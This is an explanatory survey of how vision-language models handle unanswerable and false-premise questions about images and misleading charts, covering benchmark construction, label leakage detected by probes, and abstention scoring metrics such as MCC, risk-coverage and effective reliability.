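# Detecting unanswerable and false-premise questions about images, and how this differs from resisting misleading charts

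## Questions without an answer and charts that mislead

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question about an image in words. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed the open-ended form of the task, in which a system has to reply in ordinary language to freely worded questions such as "How many bikes are there?" and "Is this a vegetarian pizza?" Most systems that do this today are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text. In a common design, an image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, a second component converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model generates a reply from the picture and question together.

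A model that answers questions about images can fail because it reads the picture badly, but the input can also be at fault. A user may ask for the colour of a horse in a photograph that has no horse in it, or supply a chart that contains the answer but is drawn in a way that leads many readers to a wrong one. Both inputs can lead a model to a false reply, but it should correct the user or decline to guess in the first case and answer the question in the second.

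Early VQA datasets left out unanswerable questions almost by design. Agrawal and colleagues asked crowdworkers for questions that would stump a "smart robot" but that any human could easily answer while looking at the scene. Davis (2021) points out in *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* that a system trained only on answerable questions will always produce an answer, because an answer was the right output in every example it learned from. Unanswerable questions are common when people ask out of practical need. Blind and visually impaired people use the VizWiz app to photograph something and ask about it, and Davis reports that 28% of the questions in the VizWiz dataset are unanswerable.

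### What a question takes for granted

"What colour is the horse?" presupposes that there is a horse. A presupposition is a claim that a question treats as already agreed, and anyone who answers directly, for example with "brown", accepts the claim too. When the image shows that the claim is untrue, the question has a false premise. The claim can also be about what people are doing or what kind of object is shown. Davis asks "Which woman is punching the man?" about a photograph of a picnic where nobody is punching anybody, and "What colors are the boots?" about the same photograph, where the shoes are sandals.

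A question that offers a choice between options can also presuppose that an object is present. Either answer to "Is the horse to the left or to the right of the fence?" implies that there is a horse. *PVFH-Bench* (2026), a test set that includes false-premise questions, fills templates of this kind (left or right, above or below, closer or farther, larger or smaller) with an object that is absent from the scene. "Is there a horse?" presupposes nothing about horses, so "no" is a complete and correct answer if the image has none. An object's absence therefore makes a question unanswerable only when the question depends on the object being there.

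Other questions fit the image but can't be answered from it because the detail they need is behind something, out of focus, outside the frame or beyond what a camera can record. These are cases of missing visual evidence. Davis's picnic example includes nearly every kind. Viewers can't make out a detail as fine as whether the woman in the centre is wearing lipstick, and they can't see from outside whether the plastic pitcher contains lemonade. The object casting the shadow on the blanket is outside the frame. A photograph is also unlikely to show whether the woman has perfect pitch.

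Whether an image contains enough evidence to answer a question depends partly on who is looking. Davis cannot name the tree from the piece of trunk in the corner of the picnic photograph, but he allows that a more knowledgeable viewer might. He therefore distinguishes "I don't think it's possible to tell" from "I can't judge", which suits cases where someone else perhaps could. One example question from Agrawal and colleagues, "Does this person have 20/20 vision?", is borderline. It seems impossible to answer from a photograph, but a pair of glasses would be strong evidence. Careful people will always disagree about some borderline questions.

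*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) defines answerability as whether the image provides sufficient evidence to answer the question. It labels each unanswerable question with one or more of six causes: the relevant region is too small or too coarse, something blocks it, it lies outside the frame, its text is unreadable, the object asked about is absent, or the question needs outside knowledge. This scheme groups questions about absent objects with questions about blurred or cropped ones, which is reasonable if a model only has to decide whether to answer, but less so if its reply is also supposed to help the user.

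Knowing why a question is unanswerable also helps the person who asked it decide what to do next. *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (2020) separates unrecognisable pictures from recognisable ones in which the needed content is out of view, so that photographers can be told how to make their question answerable. Someone who wants to know what a tin contains may need to hold the camera still or turn the tin round, and the label "unanswerable" doesn't indicate which.

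### Answering, abstaining and correcting

Abstention means declining to answer because the evidence does not settle the question. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, write the task down as a function f. Its input is a pair (I, q), where I is the evidence and q the question. Its output is either a member of the set of possible answers or the special symbol ABSTAIN, which in practice is a phrase such as "I don't know". The function should satisfy two conditions:

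- f(I, q) = the correct answer, if the evidence settles the question;
- f(I, q) = ABSTAIN, if it does not.

A question is answerable when the evidence unambiguously supports one answer. Missing or contradictory evidence doesn't do this, and neither does evidence that supports two answers equally well. For example, if a picture shows two men, one in a red shirt and one in a blue shirt, "What colour is the man's shirt?" has no single answer, however sharp the photograph is. A person would ask which man was meant. In the formal task, the correct response is ABSTAIN.

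Each condition is trivial to meet alone. A model can meet the second perfectly by always abstaining, though it would then be useless, and it can meet the first without ever abstaining. Meeting both with the same model is difficult when the input contains no indication of which condition applies.

ABSTAIN is a formally correct output for a question with a false premise, such as the horse question, but "I don't know" is a poor reply because it suggests a horse whose colour is hard to make out. Davis recommends denying the premise ("There's no horse in the picture") and, where possible, clearing up the confusion behind it ("Those aren't boots, they're black sandals"). A premise correction is a reply that names the false premise and describes what the image does show. Scoring rules do not always give such a reply more credit than a bare refusal. The grading instructions of *PVFH-Bench* give both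 the same mark, because they count a reply as correct if it states that the object is not present, rejects the premise, refuses the spatial comparison, or declines because the object is absent.

Correcting a premise also carries a risk that abstaining avoids, because the correction makes a claim about the image that may be wrong. A model therefore needs evidence that the premise is false before correcting it, whereas it can abstain whenever the evidence is insufficient. Suppose a photograph shows a stable with its door shut, and the question is again what colour the horse is. No horse is visible, but one may well be behind the door, so the answer "There is no horse" claims too much. The right answer is "The door is closed, so the picture doesn't show one."

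### Two bars and four questions

A misleading chart is one whose design invites a wrong reading, whether or not its designer intended this, although a reader can still recover the true values from it. In *Is this chart lying to me?*, Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues (2025) note that many misleading charts come from honest design errors, and others from people who want to spread disinformation. They exclude charts that are merely confusing, such as those with no title or with overlapping marks, which are hard to read but do not push the reader towards a particular wrong conclusion.

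Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of a misleading design in *Chart Deception in Vision-Language Models* by drawing the same data twice. One version is a faithful chart, and the other differs from it by exactly one deceptive change. Both have the same correct answer, which a script computes from the data table, but some designs can make that answer hard to read from the chart. For example, one category gives regions of a map nearly identical shades. If the shades are too similar to tell apart by eye, readers can't recover the values, and the chart makes the question unanswerable instead of just misleading them.

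A small example keeps the two apart. A bar chart has two bars, A = 50 and B = 55, and its vertical axis starts at 40 instead of zero. The tick labels are there and they are correct. Measured in the units of the axis, the drawn heights are 50 − 40 = 10 and 55 − 40 = 15, so B looks 50% larger than A. In the data, B is 10% larger. If c is the value at which the axis starts, the calculation runs:

- apparent difference: (B − A) / (A − c) = 5 / 10 = 50%
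- true difference: (B − A) / A = 5 / 50 = 10%
- exaggeration: A / (A − c) = 50 / 10 = 5

Statisticians call the ratio of the drawn effect to the real one the lie factor. It is 1 when the axis starts at zero and grows without limit as the start of the axis approaches the value of the smaller bar. An axis that began at 45 would make B look twice as large as A. Mahbub and colleagues include a real example in their test, a chart that shows the revenues of Manchester United and Liverpool FC on a truncated axis, where the true gap is roughly 15%.

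**How much larger is B than A?** The tick labels put A at 50 and B at 55, so B is 10% larger. It is easy to answer 50% by comparing the drawn heights of the bars instead. Abstaining would be a mistake, since all the evidence is in the image. It is useful to mention that the axis does not start at zero, but the response should still give the 10% figure.

**What is the value of C?** The premise is false because the chart has no bar C, so any number is wrong. The best reply corrects the premise and lists the bars the chart does have, A at 50 and B at 55. The source of error here is the question's wording, which implies that C has a value, and not the truncated axis. Redrawing the chart from zero would therefore not help.

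**Why did B rise?** The chart gives values but no causes, so the model should abstain for lack of evidence. The question also presupposes that B rose, which two undated bars neither confirm nor refute. Replying "B did not rise" would be as unfounded as attributing a rise to strong demand. The model can properly reply that the chart shows neither whether B rose nor why.

Erasing the tick labels from the chart in the opening example changes the right response to "How much larger is B than A?" from 10% to ABSTAIN, even though the question and the bars are unchanged. The drawing now shows only that the bar heights are in the ratio 10 to 15. If each unit of height represents an unknown amount u and the axis starts at an unknown value c, the two values are c + 10u and c + 15u, and B exceeds A by 5u / (c + 10u). This is 50% when c is zero and approaches zero as c grows. So, provided the axis does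 not start below zero, a helpful reply could still say that B is larger by at most 50%, but it could not give an exact figure. Many readers will assume that the bars start at zero and answer 50% anyway. Printing 50 and 55 above the bars would make the question answerable again.

Erasing the labels is a minimal edit that changes the evidence and almost nothing else. *VB* (2026), a benchmark about what photographs make visible, uses such edits to test whether a model's judgement changes when, and only when, the underlying evidence changes. A model that answers "50%" to both versions of the two-bar chart makes two different errors, misreading the labelled version and inventing a figure for the unlabelled one.

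We can sort all these cases by whether the image is enough to answer the question and whether it suggests a wrong answer. The first determines which kind of reply is right, and the second affects how easily a model will miss that reply. For comparison, the table also includes the faithful version of the chart, with the axis starting at zero.

| | The image invites a wrong answer | The image does not invite a wrong answer |
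|---|---|---|
| **The image settles the answer** | How much larger is B, on the axis from 40? Answer 10%; the bars suggest 50%. | How much larger is B, on an axis from zero? Answer 10%; the bars agree. |
| **The image does not settle the answer** | How much larger is B, with the tick labels erased? Abstain; the bars still suggest 50%. | Why did B rise? Abstain. What is the value of C? Correct the premise. |

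## How test questions without an answer are made

To test whether a model abstains when it should, researchers need questions that they know an image cannot answer. Some come from people who sincerely wanted an answer and didn't realise that their picture couldn't provide it. Researchers create the rest by making answerable questions unanswerable, or by writing new questions that a picture can't answer. Altering existing questions takes little work and lets researchers control why a question can't be answered. However, it also tends to leave patterns that a model may use to recognise the altered questions instead of checking them against the picture.

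### Questions from blind photographers

The unanswerable questions in VizWiz come from ordinary use of the app. In *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) turned four years of the app's records into a dataset. Its 11,045 users had asked 72,205 spoken questions and agreed to share 48,169 of them anonymously. Crowdworkers transcribed the recordings to keep users' voices out of the data. The team and more crowdworkers then removed recordings of fewer than two words and anything that might identify someone, such as a face, a bank statement, a prescription or an addressed envelope.

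For each of the remaining 31,173 questions, ten crowdworkers either gave a short answer or chose one of two labels. "Unsuitable image" meant that the picture was too poor to use (all black, say, or too blurred), as with one user's "What type of soup is this?" "Unanswerable" meant that the answer wasn't in the picture, as with another user's "When is the expiration date?" The two labels together make up the 28% of questions that Davis cites as unanswerable.

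The questions in VizWiz come from real use, but the selection is skewed. Someone who asks what kind of soup is in a tin is usually holding the tin, so the dataset has many questions whose photographs lack the needed evidence and probably few with false premises. The privacy filter skews the selection further by removing envelopes with a legible address. "Who is this mail for?" appears among the published examples with the label "unanswerable", and after this filtering it could hardly have had any other label. Any remaining question about mail is therefore likely to be unanswerable, and a model could learn that without looking at the photograph.

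The labels also come from votes by sighted crowdworkers, who don't always agree. When He and Chen took training examples from VizWiz, they accepted a question as unanswerable only if at least seven of the ten workers had said it was.

### Spoiling a question that had an answer

The crudest way to make a question unanswerable is to pair it with a random picture, as some early test sets did. A question about a giraffe is easy to reject when the photograph shows a kitchen. For *UNK-VQA*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2023) tried to keep the unanswerable questions relevant to the picture. They started from VQA v2, a standard set of questions about everyday photographs, and dropped the yes/no questions, because reversing the meaning of a yes/no question often just changes the answer from yes to no.

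Two of their five edits change the question. Word replacement swaps a noun for one of similar meaning, so that a question about a bridge becomes a question about a tunnel. Negation adds a "not", or takes one out. Both can produce sentences so odd that the wording alone gives the game away, so Guo and colleagues filtered the results with GPT-2-Large, an early language model. It gives every question Q a score

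LM(Q) = −Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁),

where wᵢ is the i-th word (strictly, word fragment) and p is the probability the model assigns to it after the ones before. The score rises as the wording gets less probable. An edited question Q′ survives only if LM(Q′) − LM(Q) ≤ 0.4. With natural logarithms, that means the edited question has to be at least two-thirds as probable as the original.

The other three edits change the picture. For image replacement, Guo and colleagues took the 50 pictures most similar to the original and favoured those with the smallest share of objects that also appear in the original or in the question and its answer. The new picture should then seem to fit the question but lack what the question is about. Object masking blacks out the relevant object. Copy-move covers the object with a rescaled piece of another part of the scene, such as the floor.

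None of these edits guarantees an unanswerable question, so Guo and colleagues had people label the results. At least three of more than 4,000 crowdworkers labelled each item, and the majority label was used. Many edited items were still answerable. In the copy of the dataset that He and Chen analysed, 61% of the items with a masked object are unanswerable, compared with only 51% of those with a replaced word. Among the items that stayed answerable, the old answer still held in 35.7% of cases. In 43.6%, the workers preferred the answer that BLIP, an older VLM, gave to the edited version, so the edit had often produced a different but valid question.

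The workers also gave a reason whenever they called a question unanswerable: it was unclear, it needed specialist knowledge, the image lacked something important, or there were several answers. They chose "unclear" most often. So a good part of UNK-VQA seems to test how a model handles muddled questions, which is useful but different from testing whether it notices missing evidence. Negating a question causes a related problem, since "What is the man not wearing?" has countless correct answers.

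*TUBench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) relied more on human authors. For one part of the benchmark, annotators wrote yes/no questions about crowded photographs, each with at least 20 objects, following a list of reasons for unanswerability taken largely from Davis. One photograph shows five people cutting a ribbon. Two are wearing black shoes and the other three people's shoes are out of sight, so "Do all the individuals participating in the ribbon-cutting wear black shoes?" can't be answered. One visible pair of brown shoes would have made the answer "no". Writing such a question takes some thought about what the visible evidence rules out, and this part of TUBench has only 500 questions.

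Another part uses screenshots of computer code. In one example, a program compares the number 1 with a random number between 0 and 10 and prints "Hello" if the random number is larger and "World" if it isn't. Nobody can tell from the screenshot whether the output is "Hello". The annotators also wrote questions about this program that can be answered, because the output can't be "hello" with a small h and the probability of "Hello" is 90%. A model that abstains whenever it sees a random function gets these questions wrong. Other screenshots leave out the line that sets a variable, or cut lines short, as a careless user might.

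TUBench's annotators made geometry problems unanswerable by deleting a necessary condition from the text, after making sure that the diagram didn't supply it. For the table questions, they hid a cell needed for the calculation. TUBench has 2,354 questions, 1,151 of them unanswerable.

*Benchmarking Visual LLMs Resilience to Unanswerable Questions on Visually Rich Documents* (Napolitano, Cagliero and Battiloro, 2026) automates nearly all of the work of making the questions. Its benchmark, VRD-UQA, covers multi-page documents that mix text with tables and figures. Software finds the names, dates, numbers and places in an answerable question and replaces up to three of them with others of the same type from the same document, so a question about 2009 might become one about 2011. It can also swap references to parts of the document, such as "caption" for "footnote" or "top" for "bottom". A language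 model then smooths the grammar. Every substitute occurs somewhere in the document, so a model that only searches for the words in the question will find them.

Napolitano and colleagues generated 2,176 candidates from 595 questions, but only 593 passed as unanswerable. Single swaps failed most often, probably because a table with a row for 2009 usually has one for 2011 too, so the changed question still has an answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a VLM from Google, judged the candidates page by page, using the list of swaps. When people reviewed questions that Gemini had marked as unanswerable, they agreed with it about 97% of the time. This suggests that few answerable questions were let in, but it doesn't show how many unanswerable ones Gemini wrongly rejected. If those were the subtle ones, the remaining questions are easier than they should be.

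The only correct reply in VRD-UQA is "No answer". For many of its questions, correcting the premise would help the user more, for example by saying that the table covers 2009, not 2011.

### Faulty options and impossible pictures

Multiple-choice tests offer another place to interfere. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, took MMBench, a general multiple-choice test for VLMs, and made three sets of questions from it, which they call MM-UPD:

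- **Absent answer** (820 questions). They deleted the correct option, and left out questions that had only two options to begin with.
- **Incompatible answer set** (919 questions). They shuffled the lists of options between questions, so that a question about a colour might come with a list of cities.
- **Incompatible image and question** (356 questions). They shuffled the images, after removing questions that suit almost any picture, such as "Is there a dog?"

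They checked all three by hand for accidental matches. The counts are from the first version of the benchmark.

In the first two sets, the image still answers the question. If a photograph shows a dog and the options for "What animal is this?" are cat, horse and rabbit, only a usable option is missing, and Miyai and colleagues accept "It's a dog" as a correct reply. The version they published in 2025 presents the benchmark as a check on whether a model that does well at multiple choice really understands the answers, which describes these two sets better than missing evidence does. The distinction also matters for methods. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) adjusted a model's internal activations to make it abstain more appropriately, and got their clearest gains on the mismatched sets and much smaller gains on the deleted answers.

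*VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) uses images of things that don't exist, rather than altering existing questions to make them unanswerable. Some images were made with image generators and show impossible scenes or animals crossed with objects. Others are pictures of fictional and mythological figures from public websites. Each of the 300 images has five questions, and each question has four options, all meant to be wrong. The questions include what a mechanical horse consumes to keep its machinery running and how Zeus generates electricity.

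I̶t is hard to defend "unanswerable" as the label for all of these.

A question about a fiction can have an answer within the fiction, so someone who says that Zeus throws thunderbolts hasn't misread anything. The image hardly matters either, since a better photograph of the horse wouldn't show what it eats. A second annotator checked only whether each image reasonably supported an answer to its question.

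VisionTrap contains no answerable questions, so a model that always abstains gets a perfect score. Saadat and colleagues told each model to return the number 5 if its answer resembled phrases such as "The answer is unknown." When they left out the answer options, LLaVA 7B, a small open model, abstained on at least 95% of the questions in every category. It then abstained on 97% of 1,000 ordinary, answerable questions from VQA v2. With the options restored, it abstained on at most 4% of the VisionTrap questions. The prompt without options still asks for an option number, and 5 is the only one it contains, so LLaVA may simply have been following the format. VRD-UQA also has only unanswerable questions, so a model that replied "No answer" to everything would pass it.

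### Labels that leak

Adding answerable questions doesn't help if a shortcut sets them apart from the unanswerable ones. A shortcut is a cue in the question alone or the image alone that reveals whether an item is answerable. He and Chen looked for shortcuts in UNK-VQA, MM-UPD, TUBench and their own benchmark, VAD-R, by showing a model only the question or only the image from each item.

He and Chen used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM, and kept its weights frozen. In the question-only condition, the model received the question and any answer options but no image. In the image-only condition, it received the image and no text. In both conditions, they recorded the vector of internal activations at the last position of the input, just before the model would start its reply. They then trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict from that vector whether the complete item was answerable. They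 trained it on four-fifths of the items and tested it on the rest, rotating so that each fifth was used once for testing, and ran the whole procedure three times. If the label depends on how the question and the image fit together, a probe trained on activations from only one of them should do no better than guessing.

| Benchmark and subset | Accuracy from the question alone (%) | Accuracy from the image alone (%) |
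|---|---|---|
| **UNK-VQA, overall** | 54.04 | 52.59 |
| Word replacement | 51.03 | 51.37 |
| Negation | 55.16 | 58.09 |
| Image replacement | 56.73 | 56.03 |
| Object masking | 61.46 | 51.09 |
| Copy-move | 55.30 | 50.91 |
| **MM-UPD, overall** | 90.17 | 54.37 |
| Absent answer | 99.84 | 57.40 |
| Incompatible answer set | 98.10 | 50.00 |
| Incompatible image and question | 50.01 | 74.71 |
| **TUBench, overall** | 68.71 | 60.88 |
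| Code | 57.29 | 61.88 |
| Photographs | 77.93 | 50.13 |
| Geometry | 77.24 | 50.00 |
| Tables | 50.00 | 99.67 |
| **VAD-R** | 48.22 | 47.56 |

Clues to whether a question is answerable are usually in the part the researchers edited. In TUBench, the unanswerable tables have a blanked cell and the answerable ones don't, so the image alone gives away the label almost every time. The question doesn't help, because it is the same in both cases. In the geometry problems, the researchers remove a condition from the text and leave the diagram unchanged, so the clue is in the text. MM-UPD's shuffled images also contain clues to the label, which He and Chen attribute to the images coming from different sources.

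MM-UPD's 90.17% needs some interpretation because the "question alone" includes the answer options. Deleting an option leaves a change in the list that the probe can detect, which is a clear flaw. If a question about a colour is followed by a list of cities, however, the mismatch is what the model is supposed to notice, and it is entirely in the text. The probe has arguably solved that task as set, but the task doesn't involve vision.

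UNK-VQA is hard to solve from the question or the image alone, harder than the table suggests. Its highest question-only score, 61.46% for object masking, is exactly the share of unanswerable items in that subset, so always guessing "unanswerable" would do as well. The same is true of its highest image-only score, 58.09% for negation. This is probably because Guo and colleagues edited the images and questions first and labelled them afterwards. Items that were still answerable after the edit went into the answerable class, so black patches and altered nouns occur in both classes.

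A model can score well on a leaky benchmark without comparing the question with the image, which is the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure. For example, a model that abstained whenever a table had a blank cell would nearly always decide correctly whether to answer TUBench's table questions, without reading the questions. But it would also abstain when the question didn't need the blank cell, and it would try to answer a question about 2021 from a complete table that stops at 2020.

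A leak doesn't prove that any particular model exploits it. The probe learned from labelled examples of the same benchmark, which a model that hasn't trained on the benchmark has never seen. He and Chen's results for TUBench's tables imply that GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, recognised only 8 of the 200 unanswerable questions, although a blank cell marked nearly all of them. Qwen3-VL-Plus, a newer model, recognised 114. The scores may therefore still be meaningful for models that haven't trained on such data. The risk that a model exploits the leak is much greater when researchers use the benchmark, or data made in the same way, to train it to abstain.

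Balancing the images and the questions together would prevent a model from using either one alone to tell which questions are answerable. For example, suppose one copy of a sales table is missing the 2019 figure, another is missing the 2020 figure, and each copy is paired with a question about each year. Two of the four combinations are answerable, one for each table and one for each question. A rule based on only the table or only the question therefore classifies exactly two of the four correctly.

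For VAD-R, He and Chen instead filtered out questions whose wording gave away the label. A language model wrote candidate questions about unedited photographs, and 30,386 passed a first quality check. They then trained a question-only probe and kept roughly the third of the questions whose labels it found hardest to predict. This left 8,357 questions, of which 4,066 were supposedly unanswerable. The near-chance figures for VAD-R come partly from this filter, because it used features from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same model they later used for the diagnosis. They had already removed most of what such a probe could find, and a probe built on another model might find more. The image-only figure is less circular because they did not filter the images this way. But both figures rest on just 300 test items, against thousands for the other benchmarks, and a probe with so few examples to learn from could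 easily miss a faint cue.

Filtering of this kind also tends to select mislabelled questions, because if a question reads as though it has an answer but is labelled "unanswerable", the label may be wrong. He and Chen had a second model check the 4,066 unanswerable candidates against their images, and only 926 passed. They paired these with 926 answerable questions to make the final benchmark. A person then checked 100 of the test items and found 93 labelled and explained correctly, six wrong and one borderline.

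## How abstention is scored

Suppose a benchmark has 100 answerable questions and 100 unanswerable ones. A model answers 60 of the answerable questions correctly and 25 wrongly, and declines the other 15. It declines 40 of the unanswerable questions and answers the other 60. If each correct answer and each abstention on an unanswerable question earns a point, the model gets 100 points out of 200, or 50%, the same score as a model that replies "I don't know" to every question.

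Real models can raise their plain accuracy in the same way. Hasanov and colleagues gave LLaVA 1.6, a small open VLM, a multiple-choice version of UNK-VQA. It got 37.5% of the answerable questions and 33.2% of the unanswerable ones right. When they told it to reply "unanswerable" if the image didn't provide the answer, it got 6.1% and 93.8% right. The average of the two accuracies rose from 35% to 50%, although the model now got very few answerable questions right. They therefore compare methods by the harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b), where a and b are the two accuracies. It is zero if either accuracy is zero, and here it fell from 35.2% to 11.5%.

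### Five outcomes

Madhusudhan and colleagues sort every reply to their benchmark, MM-AQA, into one of five outcomes. The benchmark has 2,079 exam questions and questions about long documents, a little under half of which were altered to be unanswerable. The last column shows the counts for the 200-question example.

| Question | Reply | Outcome | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Right answer | True positive (TP) | 60 |
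| Answerable | Wrong answer | False positive (FP) | 25 |
| Answerable | Abstention | False negative (FN) | 15 |
| Unanswerable | Abstention | True negative (TN) | 40 |
| Unanswerable | Any answer | Answer on unanswerable (AU) | 60 |

The table departs from Madhusudhan and colleagues' wording in one place. They describe a false negative as an abstention on an unanswerable question, but their formulas only work if it is an abstention on an answerable one. They divide by TP + FP + FN to get the accuracy on answerable questions, so all three must be counts of answerable questions. In their appendix, they also treat a high FN count as a sign of abstaining too much, and set FN to zero for an expert who answers whenever the evidence is there.

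With N as the total number of questions, the basic measures are:

- accuracy on answerable questions = TP / (TP + FP + FN) = 60 / 100 = 60%
- accuracy on unanswerable questions = TN / (TN + AU) = 40 / 100 = 40%
- abstention rate = (FN + TN) / N = 55 / 200 = 27.5%

The abstention rate means little without the two accuracies. A rate of 50% would match the share of unanswerable questions in the example, but a model could reach it by declining only the answerable ones.

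Misreading a chart counts as a false positive if the chart contains the answer. Chart researchers separately measure how far a misleading design shifted the answer, using their own scores, such as the Deception Score.

Madhusudhan and colleagues also combine the five counts into a single number, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). In its ordinary form, it measures how well two yes/no classifications agree, from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Their version treats answering an unanswerable question as a second kind of false positive, so FP + AU replaces FP throughout:

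MCC = [TP · TN − (FP + AU) · FN] / √[(TP + FP + AU)(TP + FN)(TN + FP + AU)(TN + FN)]

For the example, this is (60 · 40 − 85 · 15) / √(145 · 75 · 125 · 55) = 1,125 / 8,647, or about 0.13.

A score of 0.13 is further above chance than a baseline of zero suggests. Abstaining at random scores zero on the ordinary coefficient, and Madhusudhan and colleagues list that value, but their own formula gives a lower one because it also counts wrong answers to answerable questions as false positives. If the example model declined the same share of questions but chose them at random, and was equally accurate when it answered, it would score about −0.13.

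A model can also abstain on exactly the right questions and still score well below 1. If it declined all 100 unanswerable questions and none of the 100 answerable ones, but got only 60 of its answers right, its coefficient would be 0.65. For the same reason, Madhusudhan and colleagues' estimate for human experts on MM-AQA's exam questions is only 0.78, even though they assume that experts never decline an answerable question and decline 98.5% of the unanswerable ones. The coefficient therefore mixes skill at answering with skill at abstaining. It is undefined for a model that always or never abstains, because the formula then divides by zero.

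### What a wrong answer costs

Accuracy on answerable questions falls by the same amount whether a model answers wrongly or declines. For a blind person asking about a medicine label, a wrong answer is usually much worse, since they may have no way to check it. Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, use two measures that keep errors and abstentions apart. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers, and risk is its average error on those questions. If gᵢ is 1 when the model answers question i and 0 when it abstains, and Accᵢ is the accuracy of its answer, then for n questions:

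- coverage = Σ gᵢ / n
- risk = Σ (1 − Accᵢ) gᵢ / Σ gᵢ

Accuracy can be a fraction here because ten people answered each question in the dataset, VQA v2. An answer earns 0.3 if one of the ten gave it, 0.6 if two did, 0.9 if three did and 1 if four or more did. In the 200-question example, where each answer is either right or wrong, coverage is 145 / 200 = 72.5%. Risk is 85 / 145, or about 59%, if every answer to an unanswerable question counts as an error.

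In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence score is above a threshold its operator chooses. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk too. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold.

Suppose a model's answers to four questions, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right. Its risk is 0% if it answers only the first one or two, 33% if it answers three, and 25% if it answers all four. If the user will accept a risk of at most 10%, the model can answer two of the four questions, so its coverage at 10% risk is 50%. At 25% risk its coverage is 100%. The area under the risk-coverage curve summarises risk across all thresholds, so a smaller area is better. Low coverage isn't always a fault, because even a perfect model answers only 50% of a test where half the questions are unanswerable.

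Some users will find it easier to say how bad a wrong answer is than to choose an acceptable risk. For them, Whitehead and colleagues propose a score called effective reliability, with a penalty c for wrong answers. Each question x contributes:

- Acc(x), if the model answers and its answer earns any credit;
- −c, if the model answers and its answer earns none;
- 0, if the model abstains.

The score is the average over all questions. Whitehead and colleagues report it for penalties of c = 1, 10 and 100, and choose the confidence threshold that maximises it on separate validation data. If a model abstains exactly when its answer would have zero accuracy, its effective reliability equals its ordinary accuracy for any c. The penalty doesn't apply to partly correct answers, so an answer that only one annotator gave still scores 0.3 when c is 100.

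The score was designed to handle a model's uncertainty about its own answers, rather than questions that nobody could answer from the image. It can be extended to unanswerable questions by counting any answer to one as entirely wrong. The example model then scores 60 − 25 − 60 = −25 at c = 1, or −0.125 per question. A model that always abstains scores 0, and the example model would beat that only if c were below 60 / 85, or about 0.71.

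The penalty c also determines when a model should answer. If its answer has probability p of being right and earns no partial credit, answering adds p − (1 − p)c to the score on average. This is positive only if p is greater than c / (1 + c), which is 50% for c = 1, about 91% for c = 10 and about 99% for c = 100.

A change to a model can improve some of these scores but not others. Suppose the example model abstained on the 25 answerable questions it had got wrong, and its other responses stayed the same.

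| Measure | Example model | More cautious version | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Accuracy on unanswerable questions | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Harmonic mean of the two | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| Abstention rate | 27.5% | 40% | 100% |
| MCC, five-outcome form | 0.13 | 0 | undefined |
| Effective reliability, c = 1 | −0.125 | 0 | 0 |

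Most users would prefer the cautious version, since it gives all the same right answers and 25 fewer wrong ones. Its effective reliability is therefore higher, but its MCC falls to zero because it declines the same share of answerable and unanswerable questions, 40%. The MCC fits the formal task, in which a model should answer every answerable question. Effective reliability is more useful for deciding whether to deploy a particular model, because any model will be unable to answer some answerable questions.

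### Scoring questions in pairs

Each faulty question in MM-UPD has an intact counterpart, for example the same question with the correct option still in the list. Miyai and colleagues use these pairs to calculate dual accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model answers the intact question correctly and rejects the faulty one. A model that always answers or always abstains scores zero.

Dual accuracy can't be calculated from the two separate accuracies. If the 200 questions in the example formed 100 pairs, its accuracies of 60% and 40% would allow a dual accuracy anywhere from 0% to 40%, depending on how often both successes fell in the same pair. When Hasanov and colleagues tested LLaVA 1.6 on questions with the correct option deleted, it rejected 32.3% of them, but its dual accuracy was only 24.6%. In the other 7.7% of pairs, it rejected the faulty question but also failed the intact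 one. It may not have understood those questions, so rejecting them is doubtful evidence of skill at abstaining.

Miyai and colleagues also ask each question several times with the options in different positions, and the model has to succeed every time. This makes it rare to pass by luck. With four options and four rounds, independent random guesses would pass one time in 256.

### Recognising an abstention

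All of these scores depend on deciding whether a reply is an abstention, which isn't always obvious in free text. Madhusudhan and colleagues search each reply for phrases from a fixed list, ignoring capitalisation. This takes little compute and other researchers can repeat it exactly, but it can misclassify replies in both directions. "I can't tell the brand, but it's tomato soup" contains a typical abstention phrase and still answers the question "What type of soup is this?" "There is no horse in the picture" is the ideal reply to a question about the horse's colour, but it counts as an answer unless the list includes a phrase that matches it.

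A judging model, which reads each reply and classifies it, should handle unexpected wording better than text matching does. But it can make mistakes, and switching to another judge can change the scores. He and Chen use a judging model to decide whether each free-text reply is an answer or an abstention. Miyai and colleagues try text matching first and give ChatGPT only the replies that don't match. They compared the results with human judgement.

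Researchers must also decide how to score unclear replies. Hasanov and colleagues count them as failures to abstain in their multiple-choice tests. In their text-only tests with free-form replies, they exclude any reply the judge can't classify, which inflates the score of a model that tends to be vague when it would otherwise be wrong.

A judging model can also check the reasons for an abstention, which a list of phrases can't do. He and Chen report both action accuracy and content accuracy. Action accuracy measures only whether the model answered or abstained as it should. Content accuracy also requires a factually correct answer or a valid explanation of what evidence is missing. The example model's action accuracy is (85 + 40) / 200 = 62.5%, which counts its 25 wrong answers as correct actions. One method that He and Chen tested, which starts every refusal with the same apology and lets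 the model make up the reason, reached 81% action accuracy but only 26% content accuracy.

Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by making abstention one of the options. In the multiple-choice version of UNK-VQA, Hasanov and colleagues put "Unanswerable" in a random position among four options and asked for a single letter. This makes scoring simple, but random guessing gives 25% on the unanswerable questions, and LLaVA 1.6 scored not far above that, at 33.2%.

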